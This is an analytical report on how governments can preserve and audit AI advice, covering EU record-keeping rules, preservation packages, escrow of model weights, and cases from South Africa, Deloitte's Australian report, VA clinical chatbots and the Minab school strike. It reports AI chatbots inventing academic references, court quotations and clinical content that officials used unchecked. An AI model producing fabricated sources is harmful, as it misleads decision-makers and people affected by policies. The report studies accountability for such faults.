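The EU AI Act's *Article 18* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration that the system meets the law's requirements, among other documents, for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Article 19* requires the provider to keep any automatically generated logs it controls, generally for at least six months. Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither rule requires anyone to keep the model's weights or keep the model running.

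Neither rule applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A general chatbot that a city consults about floodwalls might not count as high-risk.

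Even where the rules apply, records can be deleted years before the advice proves wrong. A provider that keeps its logs for only six months could delete the record of a conversation while the model is still in service. The ten-year period for documents starts when the system goes on the market, so if a system launched in 2028, its provider could discard the documents in 2038. If a wall that the system recommended failed in 2048, the inquiry would have to rely on whatever the city had kept.

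People who suffer harm may also run out of time to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claims generally expire ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damaged property, so a city that lost money on a badly chosen loan could not claim under it.

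### What governments can preserve themselves

The easiest precaution is to save all the model's inputs and outputs from when it gave the advice. Ku and Siddiqui propose a "preservation package" containing the documents and instructions the model received, its settings, its raw answers, the policy in force and the final decision. If the package is meant to support an independent check, someone outside the control of both the adviser and the body that compiled it should examine and sign it.

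Saved answers cannot show how the model would have responded to a question that nobody asked. A city can reduce this problem by asking about the most important alternatives while the model is still available. For a floodwall, it might ask whether the advice would change if the ground sank twice as fast or if storms became stronger. Ku and Siddiqui recommend choosing these questions in advance and listing the ones that were not asked.

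The city also has to repeat each question, because a model may not always give the same answer. If it gives the same one in all of n independent runs, the true rate of different answers could still, at the usual 95% level, be as high as

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

After 30 runs this is about 11%, and getting it below 2.4% takes 157 runs. That many runs would be a lot for a person but is fairly easy with software, as long as the city does them before the model is retired.

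*Version records* show which model produced each answer. Facchini wants providers to identify the model in every response and announce changes in advance. Public bodies should then repeat their tests when the model changes instead of once a year. OpenAI already lets customers' software look up a model's shutdown date automatically. But a model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. The reported name was Claude Fable 5.1 in both September and October 2026, yet the model's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. Facchini could not tell whether that was a lasting change or variation between runs.

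A working copy of the model is the most useful thing to keep and the hardest to obtain. Anthropic has promised to store its models' weights for as long as the company exists, which makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't give customers a right to use it. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and keeps the transcripts with the weights, but those interviews cover the model's development, use and preferences, so they can't replace testing a particular piece of advice.

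Weights alone may not be enough to reproduce the advice either, because it may also have depended on safety filters, search tools and settings that the provider has since changed. Newer Claude models, for instance, no longer accept the *temperature* setting, which customers could once use to make answers less random. Han found that a small Llama model running on a local computer with the temperature at zero gave the same decision in all 320 runs. A Claude model running on Anthropic's servers at the same temperature gave a different decision in one of 320 runs. A single difference is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that fixing the version and the temperature does not guarantee the same answer.

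Under an *escrow* arrangement, the provider would give a copy of the model to a trusted third party, which would release it in circumstances agreed beforehand, such as a public inquiry or the provider's bankruptcy. Han recommends preserving the software, data and settings along with the model. Escrow would stop the company under investigation from controlling the main evidence, and the model could remain available after the company closed. But providers may refuse to hand over their most valuable asset, and a second copy could also be stolen. The third party would also need computers that could run the model decades later.

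An open-weight model avoids most of these negotiations, because a city can store its own copy. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend this approach for medical work that must remain reproducible for a long time. If a city prefers a stronger commercial model for the original advice, it could also have an open-weight model review the same documents and keep that model for later questions. An inquiry could not use the stored model to learn what the commercial one would have done, but it could find out whether a second adviser, given the same information, would have noticed the danger.

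The table compares what each kind of evidence could contribute to a later inquiry.

| Question | Saved inputs and answers | Working copy of the old model | Current successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model advise, and on what information? | Yes | Not without the saved inputs | No |
| Would different information have changed the advice? | Only for alternatives tested at the time | Yes, if the original tools and settings also survive | Not reliably |
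| Would the city get the same bad advice today? | No | No | Yes, by testing it on the old case |
| Did the advice cause the harm? | Only in part, by showing what officials received | No | No |

Investigators need mostly evidence from outside the model to judge whether its advice caused the harm. If a floodwall fails, they need soil samples, construction records and minutes showing whether officials followed the advice. A city has to keep all of these for decades, whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

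## Cases of AI advice in government and how its faults came to light

Governments have used chatbots for only a few years, so hardly any of the advice is old enough to judge by its long-term results. People could notice most of the faults found so far without waiting for results. An exception is a missile strike on a school in Iran, where investigators know the result but still cannot say how much AI had to do with it.

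### South Africa's invented references

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. Two weeks later the outlet News24 reported that some of the academic sources cited in the draft did not exist. A letter listing six of them had prompted the investigation, according to iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*. The minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed the fault and withdrew the draft on 26 April (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

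One of the invented sources was an article by "Müller Schmidt" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*, which is a real journal. The draft cited the article to justify its rules for high-risk AI. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, reports that invented sources affected three of the policy's six main parts.

The AI's contribution is only partly clear. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. At a parliamentary hearing about a month after the withdrawal, the department's director-general said officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document, according to ITWeb, a technology news site. She said the department had also traced where the references came from, but would not give details until its investigation was over. Malatsi admitted that nobody had checked the references one by one, although the draft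 had passed through the department, the minister's office and the cabinet.

The consequences have fallen mainly on two officials, whom the department suspended on 30 April while it investigated (Moyo, 2026, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*). At the hearing, members of parliament worried that the two might be scapegoats for poor supervision. They also complained that the department had talked about its remedies but said little about what had happened. The policy has been set back by most of a year. In May the department hoped to publish a new draft in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising it by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*).

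South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials in the same week, after News24 found more than 100 invented references in its white paper on citizenship and immigration. The department replied that the references appeared only in a list at the end and that the paper still stated its policy accurately. That may be true, but readers still can't check what evidence the policy rests on.

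### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to independently review problems with a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The review was therefore itself a kind of after-the-fact check. Deloitte's report came out on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*, and found widespread problems.

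Tadros and Karp (2025) revealed in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte's report cited three academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and that Deloitte later admitted using AI to produce it.

A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that a deputy secretary forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer by the end of the day. On 27 August, less than eight weeks after the report came out, the journalist sent a further list of errors in the report's citations of court cases.

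The department quietly put a corrected version on its website in early October, just before a long weekend. It left out more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes. Deloitte sent the head of the department a written apology on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025) and refunded just over A$97,000 of its roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive.

The refund, 22% of the fee, worked like a small clawback. On its own, it would be a weak deterrent. If only one in ten such faults came to light, a firm would expect to lose about A$9,700 in refunds on a report like this, or 2% of its fee. Bad publicity probably hurt Deloitte more than the refund did. But publicity also depends on someone finding the fault, and here that took an academic who knew the subject and was willing to go to a newspaper.

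### Clinical notes that nobody can trace

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large health service for veterans. It gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which they may use with patients' information. In January 2026 its internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, published *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warned of a potential risk to patients. The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

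The inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another through an internal application. Of these, 79 were for clinical work, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. The department did not review such prompts or test what they produced, and it could not measure how much staff used the chatbots for patient care.

The department treated another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, much more strictly. The tool listens to appointments and drafts notes, and the department classed it as "high-impact", which meant testing it in advance and monitoring it in use. The chatbots were often doing a similar job without those safeguards. The department's AI leaders had compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chatbots write new text instead of finding existing pages.

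If a chatbot's mistake harmed a patient, the department would probably not find out that AI was involved. Its staff report medical errors and near misses through a system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year but had no category for AI. The department's patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 without getting a decision. The inspectors searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. There was also no way to tell afterwards which notes a chatbot had drafted.

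That result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a report will mention AI only if someone notices the error, knows that a chatbot wrote the passage, and thinks it worth recording. If, for illustration, these had chances of 50%, 10% and 20%, each given the one before, only 1% of harmful errors would lead to a mention of AI. Even after 100 such errors, there would be a 37% chance that no report mentioned AI.

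The inspectors did not identify any patient who had been harmed. They cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found that 1.5% of the output was invented and that 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Those figures may not apply to the VA, whose staff use different prompts and may check the drafts more or less carefully.

This is also the only case in which the fault came to light without a complaint. Patients could hardly have complained, because they would seldom know that a chatbot had helped write their notes. Finding the fault therefore took what McCubbins and Schwartz call a "police patrol" rather than a "fire alarm". The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, but checked its output against the originals.

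No individual has been punished. After the January warning, the department brought its patient safety centre into its oversight of AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The department also accepted the three recommendations in the June report, one only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning.

### The school in Minab

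On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, about 120 of them children, although nobody has published a final count. US forces have not publicly accepted responsibility.

The most detailed account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and playground markings. An American intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a computer system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the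 site as military.

Staff loaded this listing and many others into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources to help commanders choose targets and run operations. The school became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

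The officials also blamed staff cuts. The Pentagon had removed about 90% of the people from several teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. A review was not required, and the officials did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Maven also uses other AI tools, including Anthropic's model Claude. When they asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike, he said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played,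 but he believed a human had made the final decision.

Knowing that a human made the decision is not enough to determine what the AI contributed. An official with a few minutes to approve a long list may simply accept whatever is on it. Amodei's answer also shows that a provider may be able to tell an inquiry little, because in this case the customer holds the records of what the model did.

### What is established about the strike

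Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that American missiles had hit the school. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. He set no deadline and said it would take "as long as necessary" (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, Fox News, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By September the investigation had been almost complete for several months. The Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

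The main public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. It also concluded that the failure to check the target went beyond negligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The experts thought the school building was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by a stray missile. The US State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

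The Pentagon officials stressed an old label that nobody had corrected, while the UN mission said that American forces had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but they describe different errors, and Maven may have had less to do with acting on a mistaken report about a commander than with trusting an old database.

It is therefore reasonably well established that American missiles hit the school and that nobody had properly checked the target. The claims that Maven recommended the target and that staff relied on Maven too much rest on accounts from anonymous officials. No public evidence shows whether Claude processed this target.

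### What would have happened without the AI

To work out how much Maven contributed, an investigator would have to establish what staff would have done without it. The wrong label was already in the database, so people drawing up the list by hand might have chosen the same building. Armed forces made terrible mistakes before they had AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But staff who spent hours on a list might have looked at a recent photograph of the site, and staff who did not expect the software to catch old intelligence might have checked for it themselves.

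Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. So a warning of this kind was technically possible, but that doesn't show that Palantir had agreed to provide one. A warning feature also might not have worked at Minab, because the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system.

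Searching for a single cause may be a mistake. Suppose that an updated database, a review by the civilian harm team and an automatic warning would each have stopped the strike. Then the lack of each was a cause of the deaths, and blaming the database would not excuse the software or the staff cuts. Nobody could sensibly say that AI was responsible for a third of the harm. An investigator can still ask which safeguard would be cheapest to restore and who decided to do without it.

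Many of those decisions came well before the strike. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) argues that voters in cities that hand work over to AI react once results become visible, long after officials and designers have set the system's priorities. At Minab, someone had already decided which databases to connect, how quickly staff should work and how many people should look out for civilians.

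Amnesty International UK has asked investigators to examine how AI may have been used at every step of the targeting. They can do this only if the military kept records of what Maven displayed, who saw it, how long they had, and which sources it drew on. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

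### Faults on the page and faults in the results

The speed with which people found these faults depended heavily on the evidence they needed.

| Case | How people found the fault | Time until someone outside noticed | Consequence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | By looking up references | 2 weeks | Draft withdrawn, two officials suspended |
| Deloitte report | By looking up references and court cases | Less than 8 weeks | Apology and a 22% refund |
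| VA clinical notes | By inspecting how staff used chatbots | Unknown, as nobody measured the use | Changes due by April 2027 |
| Minab strike | From satellite images, officials' accounts and a UN inquiry | Days for the American role, but the role of AI is still disputed | No public acceptance of responsibility |

Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a policy document cites an article that does not exist, without knowing whether the policy was good or what would have happened under a different one. The check works as well on the day of publication as 20 years later.

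If the South African draft had cited only real articles but had misjudged which uses of AI were dangerous, the cabinet would have approved it, and parliament might eventually have turned it into law. To find the misjudgment years later, someone would have had to trace any harm to the policy and compare it with the harm that would have occurred under rules nobody had tried.

The South African and Australian cases are therefore weak evidence that governments can hold AI advisers to account by their results. In both cases, people successfully checked how a document had been prepared, but nobody judged the advice by what happened after officials followed it. The South African policy never took effect, and critics of Deloitte's report objected to its sources.

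Invented references are still a useful warning sign, because they show that nobody read the source and make it more likely that nobody checked the rest. But they may soon disappear. Software can already check whether an article exists, and models that search for their sources should invent fewer of them. Officials could then rely on AI just as carelessly without leaving invented references for journalists to find.

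### How many faults nobody finds

It is tempting to collect cases like these and draw conclusions about AI advice in general. But a fault appears in such a collection only if someone discovers it, so the number of known faults is

faults found = faults that exist × chance of discovery

A list of 20 known cases would look the same whether there were 20 faults and people found them all, or 2,000 and people found 1%.

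The mix of cases is misleading too. Suppose 100 government documents contain invented references and 100 decisions followed plausible but mistaken AI advice. If people discover the fault in half of the documents and 2% of the decisions, the collection will contain 50 cases of invented references and 2 of mistaken advice. A reader would conclude that invented references made up 96% of the problem, when the two faults were equally common.

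A collection of cases made at the end of 2026 can include advice given in 2025 only if the fault appeared in less than two years. Faults that take longer are missing, so such a collection will always make faults seem quick to appear.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. South Africa's two departments suspended staff within a week of each other. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) noted that this raised questions about how widely officials were using AI unchecked. The timing could mean that the practice was common, or it could reflect closer checking, since News24 found both faults and its journalists were bound to find more once they had learned to check reference lists. A country without such journalists might have just as many faults that go unreported.

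These cases also cannot show that AI gives worse advice than people do. News outlets rarely report on policy papers whose references are all correct, and human consultants make mistakes too.

Estimating how common faults are requires checking a random sample of documents, much as Brazil chose towns to audit by lottery. If reviewers checked every reference in 300 randomly chosen policy papers and found invented ones in 15, the true share of papers with them would probably be between 3% and 8%. If they found none, it would probably be below 1%. The VA could similarly ask doctors to compare a random sample of clinical notes with the original records. It would first have to start labelling the notes that chatbots draft, to tell AI mistakes from human ones.

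Another method is to have two teams search the same documents separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all of them. That suggests a total of 30, of which the teams together have found 25 and missed 5. If both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, as two similar AI models might, the real total will be higher. Neither method can count advice whose harm has not happened yet.
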